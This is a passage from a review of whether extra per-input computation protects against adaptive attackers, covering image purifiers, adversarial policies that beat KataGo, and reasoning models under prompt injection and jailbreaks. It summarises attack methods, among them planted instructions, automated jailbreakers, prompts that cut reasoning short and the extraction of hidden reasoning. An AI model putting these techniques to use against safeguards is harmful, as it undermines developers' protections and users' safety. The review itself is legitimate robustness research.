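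The bottom four start from a static model with little or no robustness. The extra step did raise their robust accuracy, but three of the gains were about five points or less. SOAP, for example, took 518 times as long per image and reached a robust accuracy of only 3.7%.

ADP is the exception, with a gain of 33.7 points. Some of that gain may come from the separate network and what it has learned about natural images, or from the random noise, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of optimizing on each image. ADP's result is still well below that of an ordinary adversarially trained classifier, which takes 1/176 as much computation to run.

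ATLD+ shows that adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness either. Its static model, trained with a variant of adversarial training, scored 65% under a fairly weak attack but 7.7% under a stronger one.

The developers' figures were too high mainly because of how they tested. Several attacked the static model and then fed the resulting images to the full defense, so the attack didn't account for the extra step. The developers of closed-loop control argued that an adaptive attack on their defense was infeasible. Croce and colleagues attacked it using only a rough approximation of the defense's gradient, and robust accuracy fell from 34.5% to 9.5%, then to 5.6% with a better search.

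AutoAttack, the standard testing program, returns the original image by default when it fails to fool a classifier. Developers who ran it on a robust static model and then tested their own defense on the output were therefore using mostly unaltered images, which they counted as attacks the defense had stopped. SODEF scored 60.9% in a test of this kind, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues used the altered images, including those that had failed to fool the static model.

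### Why a predictable response helps so little

A defense that optimizes on each image acts after the attacker, but the attacker can still work out in advance what it will do. The purifier P and the classifier f together form one larger classifier, whose rules stay the same from one image to the next. An attacker who knows those rules looks for the change δ that maximizes L(f(P(x + δ)), y) instead of L(f(x + δ), y). This is the same kind of problem, but it takes a longer calculation.

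The gradient can be hard to compute correctly. A purifier might take forty small steps, each depending on the one before, and the attacker has to trace how a changed pixel affects all of them. If the attacker's program treats some steps as constants, the gradient is wrong and the defense looks stronger than it is. This is a difficulty for the tester, and it goes away once someone writes the program correctly.

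The attacker also has the correct label and can aim directly at a wrong one, while the defense has to rely on a substitute, such as whether two copies of the image get the same answer. An attacker can look for a change that satisfies the substitute and still produces the wrong label. The clearest example is Anti-adversary, which adjusts the image to make the classifier more confident in whatever label it already predicts. If the attacker has already changed that label, the adjustment makes the classifier more confident in the mistake. Croce and colleagues conclude that such a defense cannot gain any real robustness, and that the apparent gain came from disrupting attacks that rely on confidence scores. An attack that used only the final label did equally well with and without the defense.

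Extra trained networks bring flaws of their own, which the attacker can exploit. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024; published at NeurIPS 2025) studies purifiers built on diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. Such a purifier adds noise to an image and then removes it step by step, and its developers expected the result to look like a natural image whatever the attacker had done. Kassis and colleagues argue mathematically that an attack with correct gradients steers the purifier itself into producing images that the classifier will misread.

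A purifier that adds fresh noise each time is harder to attack because its response is not fully predictable. Attackers usually run the purifier many times and look for a change to the input that works on average. This attack needs more computation and is less exact, and some protection can remain.

### How far the result extends

AID-purifier was the only defense that Croce and colleagues tested on datasets other than CIFAR-10. They also tried it on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. It lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 23.3% to 18.2% but raised it on SVHN from 10.5% to 29.1%. However, a stronger attack reduced the SVHN figure to 25.0%, well below the more than 40% that a static classifier can reach with standard adversarial training.

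The attacker in these tests could make only small changes to pixels, but knew everything about the defense except its random numbers. Per-input adaptation can help a great deal against an attacker who does not know about it. On SVHN, AID-purifier had a robust accuracy of 62.0% on images made to fool the static model, more than twice its robust accuracy against an attack on the full defense. A defensive AI system might therefore benefit from adapting to each input for as long as its workings stay secret.

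The defenses also kept no memory of earlier inputs. The label-only attack on Anti-adversary could make up to 10,000 queries, and a system with memory across inputs might have detected thousands of nearly identical pictures and stopped answering. The results do not cover other ways of using computation on an input, such as the extra thinking time of reasoning models. Croce and colleagues say that their results do not rule out adapting at test time altogether, and they suggest that a defense could be worthwhile if the computation it added forced the attacker to add even more.

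There is some evidence that attacking such systems takes a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a diffusion purifier that takes only nine steps. The attack reduced accuracy to an average of 28.1% on 64 images that the system had classified correctly, but it took two A100 graphics processors two days, or about an hour and a half of processor time per image. That could deter a small-time fraudster but is unlikely to deter an adversary with a data center.

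The same heavy computation limits how thoroughly researchers can test. Kassis and colleagues used 256 images from each dataset, and *NADD* (2026), which introduces a newer diffusion purifier, reports results for 512. With samples this small, differences of two or three percentage points between studies mean little.

### Diffusion purifiers

DiffPure (2022) is the best-known diffusion purifier, and estimates of its robustness have fallen far. Liu and Wei (2025) review these estimates in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. DiffPure's developers reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. Two later groups with better attacks measured 46.84% and 45.83%, and a third measured 16.8% when the attacker knew the purifier's random numbers.

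The last figure probably understates the protection in practice, because a defender can easily generate new random numbers for each image and keep them secret. But secrecy helps less if the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly.

Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure using corrected gradients. Its robust accuracy was 48.05% when they purified each attacked image once, and 17.19% when they purified it ten times and counted any mistake as a success for the attacker. A defense that takes the majority vote over ten purified copies scored 39.45%. Which figure applies depends on whether the defender can cut the attacker off after a few failures. Some of the purifier's apparent weakness therefore comes from keeping no memory of earlier inputs.

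DiffPure provides some protection, since the same classifier without it scores about zero. Liu and Wei trace this protection to the way the purifier, when its random numbers stay fixed, squeezes all the images near a given picture into a region with about a quarter of the original radius. A small change by the attacker therefore has less effect on what the classifier sees. The rest of the measured robustness comes from randomness that makes good attacks harder to find. The purified image ends up about three times as far from the original as the attacked one was, although DiffPure's developers had supposed that purification brought it closer.

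If Liu and Wei are right, the lasting benefit comes from what the purifier's network learned in training, and more steps per image need not add to it. A test in *ADBM* (2024), the paper behind the 45.83% estimate, also suggests this. With a sampling method suited to short runs, diffusion purification had a robust accuracy of 41.21% with 100 steps per image and 41.41% with one, so the extra steps added no measurable protection.

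The pattern also seems to hold on ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and more varied than CIFAR-10's. Kassis and colleagues measured robust accuracies of about 30% to 33% for diffusion purifiers with majority voting, at an ε of 4/255. The 30 static models in Bunzel's ImageNet comparison average 46.7% at the same ε. This comparison is rough because the classifiers and test images differ.

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across many neighboring pixels. It has no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change, but a program that estimates what people notice must rate the image as almost the same as the original. Under this attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3%, even with majority voting. When they combined DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier, robust accuracy was 0.78%. Adversarial training mostly protects against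 the kind of change used in training, so its good results under the standard threat model do not extend to an attacker who ignores that model's limits.

### Recent claims and re-tests

Re-tests have continued to lower the very high robust accuracies that developers report for newer defenses. MimicDiffusion builds a new image from noise and uses the suspect image only as a guide. Its developers claimed 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Kassis and colleagues found that the original test had not traced the effect of the guidance. When they corrected this, majority voting over 128 purified copies of each image scored 25.78%, and all 128 copies were labeled correctly for only 2.73% of images.

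CLIPure, from 2025, purifies images using CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. Its developers reported scores of 91.1% for one version and 88.0% for another. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) repeated the test with an attack that accounted for every purification step, and both versions scored 0.0%.

Some recent work avoids the problem by assuming a weaker attacker. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) tests a defense for CLIP against an attacker who is "oblivious to the test-time defense", which the paper describes as the established threat model for such defenses. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) makes the same assumption and argues that it is realistic, because CLIP is public while a particular company's defense may not be. The assumption is reasonable for a casual attacker, but such tests provide little evidence about adaptive attacks. Exceptions include *ATAC* (2025), whose developers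 built two attacks with full access to their own defense.

Croce and colleagues' finding therefore still holds for the defenses that outsiders have re-tested. Adapting to each input can partly protect an otherwise undefended classifier, but adversarial training protects it better and takes far less compute to run. The failures of static image classifiers are therefore only weak evidence against a classifier staying fixed while it processes an input.

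The most serious challenge to this comes from Wesego and Rooshenas themselves. Their purifier, TARO, repairs an image using the differences between versions of it at several noise levels. The strongest version also uses a network trained on examples of attacks. Under an attack that followed the whole purification process, this version's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.5%, about 12 points above the best static model on RobustBench. They tested only 128 images, but the margin of error is roughly six points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

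It is less certain that the attack was strong enough. The version of TARO without the attack-trained network scored 88.3% against an approximate attack and 71.1% against the full one. RobustBench can't resolve this because its rules exclude defenses that use randomness or optimize on each input. If outside researchers try to break TARO and its results hold up, they will be the first good evidence in this line of work that a classifier can gain more from adapting to each image than from adversarial training alone.

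## Go programs with superhuman search and repeated retraining

As defenders, Go programs have two advantages over the image classifiers. Their task is exact, because the rules determine who has won, and the best programs play far better than any human. If such a program still loses to an adaptive attacker, the cause cannot be a vague goal or generally weak play.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, which David Wu introduced in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. Its developers keep retraining it, and its users choose how much it searches before each move, so the attacks give separate evidence about updates and about optimization power.

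### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The network learns from games KataGo plays against itself. KataGo can immediately play the move with the highest probability, but normally runs a tree search first, which explores possible continuations one position at a time.

Each step of the search starts from the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet explored. The network evaluates that position, and the result updates the estimates for the moves that led there. When it is KataGo's turn within the line, the search picks the move c with the highest value of

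V(c) + α · p(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here x is the position before the move, V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions explored so far after c, and p(c) is the probability the network gave to c. S(x) and S(c) count the positions explored from x and from c, and the constant α sets how readily the search tries moves it has barely explored. The first term favors moves with high estimated values so far, and the second favors barely explored moves to which the network gave a high probability. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the moves that are worst for KataGo. After the search, KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

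Each of these steps is a "visit", so visits per move measure how much KataGo searches. One visit means no search. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), KataGo's network alone picked the same move as a 400-visit search in 74% of mid-game positions from strong amateurs' games.

This search is a form of per-input adaptation, and KataGo learns nothing from one game to the next. The image purifiers had to optimize a substitute for the correct label. KataGo, by contrast, can in principle follow a line of play to its real outcome, but it usually stops much earlier and relies on the network's estimate of that outcome.

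### Training an attacker against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022, published at ICML 2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat KataGo. Its network was small and took about a fiftieth as much computation to run as KataGo's. The program had gray-box access to KataGo, meaning it could query KataGo's network but had no access to the weights.

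This adversary trained by playing repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo, and it learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, it faced stronger versions, and then KataGo was given more search.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, when the adversary was ahead under computer Go rules. Human players would have agreed that KataGo had won, so some observers thought KataGo was just following human conventions. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's features for human-style play, and that it lost under rules it had trained on. Training this adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute they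 estimated was used to train KataGo.

The researchers then added a rule by hand that stops KataGo from passing until it has no useful move left. The first adversary lost every game against the patched version. But the patch also stopped KataGo from passing in some standoffs where passing is the right choice, because whichever player moves first loses stones. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs. It beat the patched version consistently but lost to the original.

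Training against the patched KataGo also produced a much more serious attack, the cyclic attack. The adversary lures KataGo into surrounding a small group of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then gradually encircles and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human.

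Yet the adversary plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and it earned a rank typical of beginners in online games against the public. Human experts can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, a strong player, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked program on a Go server.

### More search with the same network

Wang and colleagues also varied how much KataGo searched while keeping its network the same. Against unpatched KataGo, the cyclic attack won every game when KataGo did not search and 97.3% at 4,096 visits. It won 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Increasing search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 visits to ten million, reduced KataGo's losses by only about a quarter.

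The last two figures come from 50 games each, so either could be off by ten points or more. The adversary had trained against KataGo using at most 131,072 visits, which favored KataGo at the higher settings. But KataGo had to run ten million visits on 1,024 parallel threads, which makes its play somewhat weaker for a given number of visits.

Extra search helps only if it goes far enough to show that the network's estimate is wrong. A Go expert on the team chose ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake at 1,600 visits. KataGo found a winning move in two of them at 5,000 visits, in five at 50,000 and in eight at 500,000. The games were against an early version of the adversary, which had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits.

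The finished adversary set longer traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 for the early version. KataGo was also tested on five positions from games it had lost at one million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five even with a billion visits. Limited search is thus one cause of KataGo's losses, but an attacker can cancel out much of the benefit of more search by training against it.

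### Training on positions from known attacks

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original cyclic adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against retrained versions of KataGo. The adversary, still using a cyclic attack, won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it used 100,000.

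For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained two adversaries against KataGo's December 2023 network. One used a new version of the cyclic attack and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The other found an unrelated weakness, which it exploited with the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. KataGo could normally take a stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids it. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but far fewer when KataGo searched more.

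Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then used 293 GPU-days to adapt an older cyclic adversary to the May network. The adapted adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring, won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped.

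Such positions made up a tiny share of KataGo's training because Wu also wanted to preserve its ordinary strength. A developer who cared mainly about security might use far more of them.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Tseng and colleagues tried this themselves, starting from the original KataGo. In each of nine rounds, KataGo first trained with a frozen copy of the latest adversary as its opponent in 18% of games. The researchers then froze KataGo and trained the adversary against it until the adversary won most games or reached a compute limit.

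KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against, soon winning more than 95% of those games at 256 visits, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. The final version lost only about 3% of games to the eighth adversary. The ninth, trained after that version was finished, won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The extra training also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The original beat the final version in 66% of games, though both were clearly superhuman.

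All nine adversaries used cyclic attacks, which differed in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A human player who can stop one version can almost certainly stop them all by capturing the stones inside the ring in time, but KataGo seems to have learned each variation separately.

The ninth adversary descended from adversaries that had trained against every earlier version, an advantage that an outside attacker might lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against the final version alone. These won 81% and 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used eight times as much search (4,096 visits). Against the ninth adversary, KataGo still lost 42% of games after a sixteenfold increase in search.

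Combining retraining with search may therefore work well against outsiders, but the researchers do not conclude that the final version is safe when it uses a lot of search. Progress in training an adversary is hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary made little headway for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved.

### A different kind of network

KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds its assessment of the board from small neighborhoods of points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

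The transformer program won two of three games against professionals, and the researchers estimate that it is slightly superhuman at 65,536 visits. The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The weakness therefore does not require a convolutional design, although a much deeper transformer might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues also cite ResTNet, another team's 2024 hybrid of the two designs, which did better on a set of cyclic positions but remained vulnerable.

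As the transformer program trained, it became stronger at ordinary Go and more vulnerable to the original cyclic adversary.

### Known attacks and new attacks

A defender resists a known attack if it beats an adversary that existed before the defender was finished. It resists new attacks if it also beats adversaries that train against the finished version. The table gives the adversary's win rate in both cases and the defender's visits per move. Compute is measured in GPU-days. The attack totals include the earlier training that each new adversary built on, and the figures in brackets are the extra training for that attack.

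| Defender | Known attack | New attack | Cost of new attack | Cost of defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 | 3,378 (1,155) | 25,888 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 3,671 (293) | 41,511 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | About 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 7,337 (1,005) | 28,296 |
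| Transformer program | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 | 2,632 (409) | 563 |

All four defenders resisted known attacks but failed to resist new ones. In every row, the defender searched at least as much against the new attack as against the known one, so a lack of search does not explain the higher losses. Unlike the other three, the transformer program never trained on the known attack, so its low losses to that attack show only that the attack transferred poorly.

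Training the new attacks took little compute compared with training the defenders, except for the transformer program, whose own training was very short. Over the nine rounds, however, training adversaries to find weaknesses took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days it took to retrain KataGo to fix them.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favors attackers, which is reasonable for a developer who has to release a version and leave it alone. That developer has to find attacks in advance, which takes more work than retraining against them, and then retrain as well. A developer who could observe each new attack in use and retrain immediately would need only to retrain, but would lose some games first. Those losses are harmless in Go, but even one successful attack on a power station might do harm.

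Neither study tested a defender of this kind. The researchers froze each retrained version before attacking it, so the adversary could practice for as long as it needed against an opponent that did not change. The December 2023 cyclic adversary comes closest to an exception, because it trained against a series of KataGo releases, switching to newer ones as they came out over several months. But KataGo did not train on that adversary's games until the following February, so the changes between those releases were not a response to the attack.

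The studies therefore show that occasional updates did not protect KataGo from the next attack, but they do not show whether faster updates would. Speed could matter a great deal. 293 GPU-days of work takes about three days on a hundred GPUs if it divides evenly, so an update every few months would leave KataGo exposed most of the time. Tseng and colleagues suggest testing defenses that update while adversaries are still learning, and some developers already repair their language-model defenses continuously.

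The results for search are also specific to Go. KataGo's search can test a sequence of moves by playing it out to a capture, but language models that use extra computing time to reason have no such exact test of their conclusions.

### Whether the fixed purpose was to blame

The attacks made KataGo lose games, and winning games is its entire purpose. This was therefore not a case of an attacker causing a kind of harm that the defender was never meant to prevent, which is one way a defender with a narrow task can fail.

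However, none of the comparisons varied the purpose. The transformer program and every version of KataGo played only Go, so the studies do not show how a more general system would have done. The adversaries had the even narrower purpose of beating one particular opponent.

Human beginners avoid the cyclic trap easily, but this doesn't show that KataGo needs broader intelligence. Beginners rely on a simple fact about Go, which a program could learn without taking on a second task. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in self-play. A program that practices only against copies of itself may rarely see the positions that a strange opponent would create. They suggest training against more varied opponents, or using methods such as DeepNash, which researchers developed for the board game Stratego. Either remedy would change how KataGo trains without changing its purpose.

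Restricting the attacker's options may also help. Tseng and colleagues' adversaries could not make their attacks work on small boards. The most successful ones needed a board of at least 11 by 11 points, and one needed 15 by 15. This may partly reflect a lack of practice, because more than half of their training games were on the full-size board. But a smaller board also allows far fewer sequences of moves, and Wu considers the 8-by-8 game tentatively solved, with KataGo able to list most of the best openings accurately.

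## Reasoning models given more computing time to defend themselves

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers can vary its optimization power while changing almost nothing else by letting it reason for longer with the same weights and task. The extra reasoning is per-input adaptation, because the model discards it after each answer.

Extra computation on each image did little to protect most image classifiers, and extra search only partly protected KataGo. A language model might do better than the image purifiers because its developers can state the rule it should follow in words, so it can check its answer against the rule itself rather than a substitute.

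### More reasoning against a fixed attack

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI on two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They asked the models for different amounts of reasoning and recorded how much computation they used, without training them to resist the attacks.

The main tasks were maths problems, ranging from simple sums to harder questions in a standard collection. The prompt included an instruction to ignore any text between two markers, and the attacker could write only between them. Depending on the test, the attacker won if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer, so it was always clear whether an attack had worked.

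The researchers also varied the attacker's effort. A many-shot attack fills the text the attacker controls with examples of the wrong behavior, and is stronger when that text is longer. An automated attacker, built on a smaller reasoning model, had up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. A third attack used the model's weights to optimize artificial "words" that no ordinary user could enter.

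On the math tasks, the success rate of a many-shot attack of any fixed length fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. The automated attacker's success rate followed a similar pattern. When the model had to answer questions from web pages with planted instructions, more reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. Reasoning also helped against the attack that used the model's weights in almost every task, but an attacker with enough unrestricted artificial words still succeeded nearly every time.

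More reasoning can help the attacker at first. When the attacker instructed models to multiply their answer by seven, those that reasoned very little rarely did so, apparently because they could not follow the instruction. With somewhat more reasoning, models followed it more often, and with even more, they identified it as an instruction to ignore.

Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content policies, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, so the success rate per attempt fell from about 9% to about 4%. The three middle levels were almost the same, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts, and each average comes from only 20 successful prompts. The improvement is real, but it offers little protection against someone who can keep trying.

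### Rules that more reasoning cannot clarify

The clearest exception came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests for harmful help. Almost every increase in reasoning made the models more robust when Zaremba and colleagues combined the benchmark's requests with 35 known jailbreaks. But the automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts when it could rewrite the requests freely, however long the model reasoned.

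The researchers blame ambiguity in the rules. Early on, the attacker usually removed any sign of bad intent, turning a request for help with wrongdoing into a general question about the same subject. OpenAI's policies might allow an answer to that question, but the benchmark's grader counted the answer as a success for the attacker because it contained relevant information. In the math tasks, by contrast, the rule was exact and stated in the prompt.

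They compare the rules to a law and the model to a judge. More time can help a judge apply a clear law correctly, but it cannot fix a loophole in the law, and it cannot always supply missing facts. For example, whether general information about online privacy is dangerous may depend on who is asking, and a model cannot always tell who that is from the question, however long it reasons.

This explanation is plausible, but it also suits the researchers' main claim, because it attributes the worst result to a flaw in the test. Some of the attacker's successes may have been harmless. Where the answers were dangerous, the fault lay in how the developers had specified the task. Such a failure does not count against limited optimization power, because more power did not change the result. It does not count against a fixed purpose either, because developers could write a better rule without giving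 the model a second purpose.

Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found prompts that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool. They also found that a model sometimes got stuck in long, unproductive reasoning. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical ones. A later study, *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025), also found that excessively long reasoning can weaken a model's refusals. Extra computation therefore helps a defender only if it is used on the threat.

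### Who can see the reasoning

OpenAI hides most of its models' reasoning from users. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that the gains depend on the reasoning being hidden. They tested 12 open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and made each one reason for a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words), from 100 to 16,000.

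When the reasoning was hidden, the results largely agreed with OpenAI's. With the most reasoning, the model QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%, and resisted about 80% of attempts to extract a secret from its prompt, up from about 60%. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain against planted instructions to prompts that explicitly told the model not to follow other instructions in the data. More reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every reasoning limit.

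They then counted a failure if the malicious content appeared anywhere in the reasoning, regardless of the final answer. By this measure, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B against planted instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Robustness against harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across the models.

Their explanation is simple. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the chance that a chain of L tokens reveals it is at least

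1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in ten thousand, the chance that the secret appears at least once is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The decline also comes partly from the measurement method, which produces longer reasoning by extending shorter reasoning. Once a secret has appeared, it stays in the reasoning, so the score can only stay level or fall.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to steal a password or get dangerous instructions can read them in the model's visible reasoning. Someone who plants an instruction in a document usually wants the assistant to act on it, and a model can mention the instruction in its reasoning without obeying it. Wu and colleagues make this distinction and treat the fall in robustness to planted instructions as the least worrying in practice.

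Hiding the reasoning does not solve the problem if the model can act while it reasons. In a simulation of such a system, Phi-4-reasoning's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Attackers can also sometimes extract hidden reasoning. In a public competition, participants exposed the reasoning of both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

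The two teams thus disagree more about when a developer can rely on reasoning than about its value. Most of the attacks in the second study were also ready-made, so its gains and losses don't show what an attacker would achieve by adapting to a particular amount of reasoning.

### Tests on newer models

Three studies each test one model against prompt injection at different levels of reasoning. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes an attacking model that was trained against a series of OpenAI models, ending with GPT-5.6-Terra, then frozen and run against that last model at three levels of reasoning. *RedPhys* (2026), a platform for testing models that interpret the physical world, includes 400 cases on Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning off and on. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) makes the same comparison for Qwen-Flash in an assistant that does office and banking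 tasks.

The table shows the share of cases in which the attack succeeded and includes Wu and colleagues' result for hidden reasoning for comparison. The benchmarks differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study | Model and test | Change in reasoning | Success with less | Success with more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | QwQ-32B | 100 to 16,000 tokens | About 65% | About 25% |
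| *Climbing the Hill* | GPT-5.6-Terra, one attempt | Low to high | 19.4% | 17.6% |
| *Climbing the Hill* | GPT-5.6-Terra, ten attempts | Low to high | 48.4% | 43.6% |
| *RedPhys* | Qwen3.5-9B | Off to high | 54.6% | 66.5% |
| *Automating Agent Hijacking* | Qwen-Flash, office tasks | Off to on | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| *Automating Agent Hijacking* | Qwen-Flash, banking tasks | Off to on | 33.3% | 66.0% |

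For GPT-5.6-Terra, high effort reduced the attacker's success by only about a tenth. The attacker could not retrain against the high setting, so even this gain might shrink. For the two Qwen models, reasoning made planted instructions more effective. The Qwen-Flash researchers suggest that it made the model better at carrying out complicated instructions but not at recognizing malicious ones. OpenAI's models had behaved similarly at very low levels of reasoning, but these later tests do not show whether much more reasoning would reverse the effect.

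*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers one way to reconcile the results, with the hypothesis that extra computation helps most when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, so models that are already fairly robust gain the most. In its experiments, reasoning added more robustness in models already trained on attacks, and model size did not explain the difference. The hypothesis would fit the poor results for the Qwen models, since they started with high failure rates in several tests, but it does not easily explain why GPT-5.6-Terra gained so little.

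The share of a model's reasoning that concerns safety may also be a better measure than the total amount. *RAPO* (2026) reports that models refused harmful requests more often when they devoted a larger share of their reasoning to safety rather than the rest of the task, and that this share shrank as the attacks became more complex. A defender with plenty of computing power can therefore still use most of it to do what the attacker asked.

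Reasoning looks more helpful in comparisons between different models. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, pressed nine leading reasoning models to change their answers over several turns of conversation. Most did significantly better than ordinary chat models, though misleading suggestions worked on all nine. The reasoning and chat models differ in their training as well as in how much they reason, so the advantage may not come from the extra computation.

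### When attack and defense both grow

So far the defender has gained power while the attacker has mostly stayed the same. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) increased both sides' resources. They mainly tested classifiers, such as spam filters, built from language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters.

Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On movie reviews, an attack that fooled the smallest model almost every time fooled one with about 12 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. But on spam, one model was easier to attack than another about one-fiftieth its size. Giving the attacker more computation steadily raised the success rate.

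The researchers then put the classifiers through repeated rounds of adversarial training. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation overall because each example took more computation to process. They were also more robust when the attacker's text moved from the end of the message to just before the end, but no model was reliably robust when it moved to the beginning.

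Howe and colleagues asked how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relation for each spam model was roughly a straight line with a slope below 1, so if the defender doubles its training, the attacker can keep up without doubling its computation. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender would have to quadruple its training to make the attacker use twice as much computation.

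A slope below 1 describes how the two sides' compute grows, not which side uses more in total. The attack in this comparison optimizes each message separately, so the attacker uses compute again for every message, while the defender trains the model once. The lines for larger models were also more favorable to the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it, but that is a long extrapolation from models that are small by current standards.

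*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures in more detail how much computation an attacker needs to breach the Qwen2.5 models. Larger models took up to 20 times as much as smaller ones with a gradient attack, but only 2.8 times as much with a simpler jailbreak method. The final success rates were similar across sizes, so the extra computation might deter an attacker with few resources but not one with many.

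### The capability gap

One side can be stronger in general ability as well as in computation. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, compared general ability by having language models try to jailbreak other models in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that the attackers would not refuse to take part. Each attacker pursued 50 harmful goals with four methods, and the success rate is the share of goals it achieved within 25 attempts, using its best method.

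The researchers measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. If a is the attacker's score, t the target's score and s the attack success rate, all as fractions between 0 and 1, the fitted relation is

ln(s / (1 − s)) = k · δ + b, where δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

The capability gap δ is zero when the two scores are equal and negative when the target is more capable. The constant b sets the success rate when the gap is zero, and k sets how quickly success changes with the gap. Each target has its own fitted line, and the median values are k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

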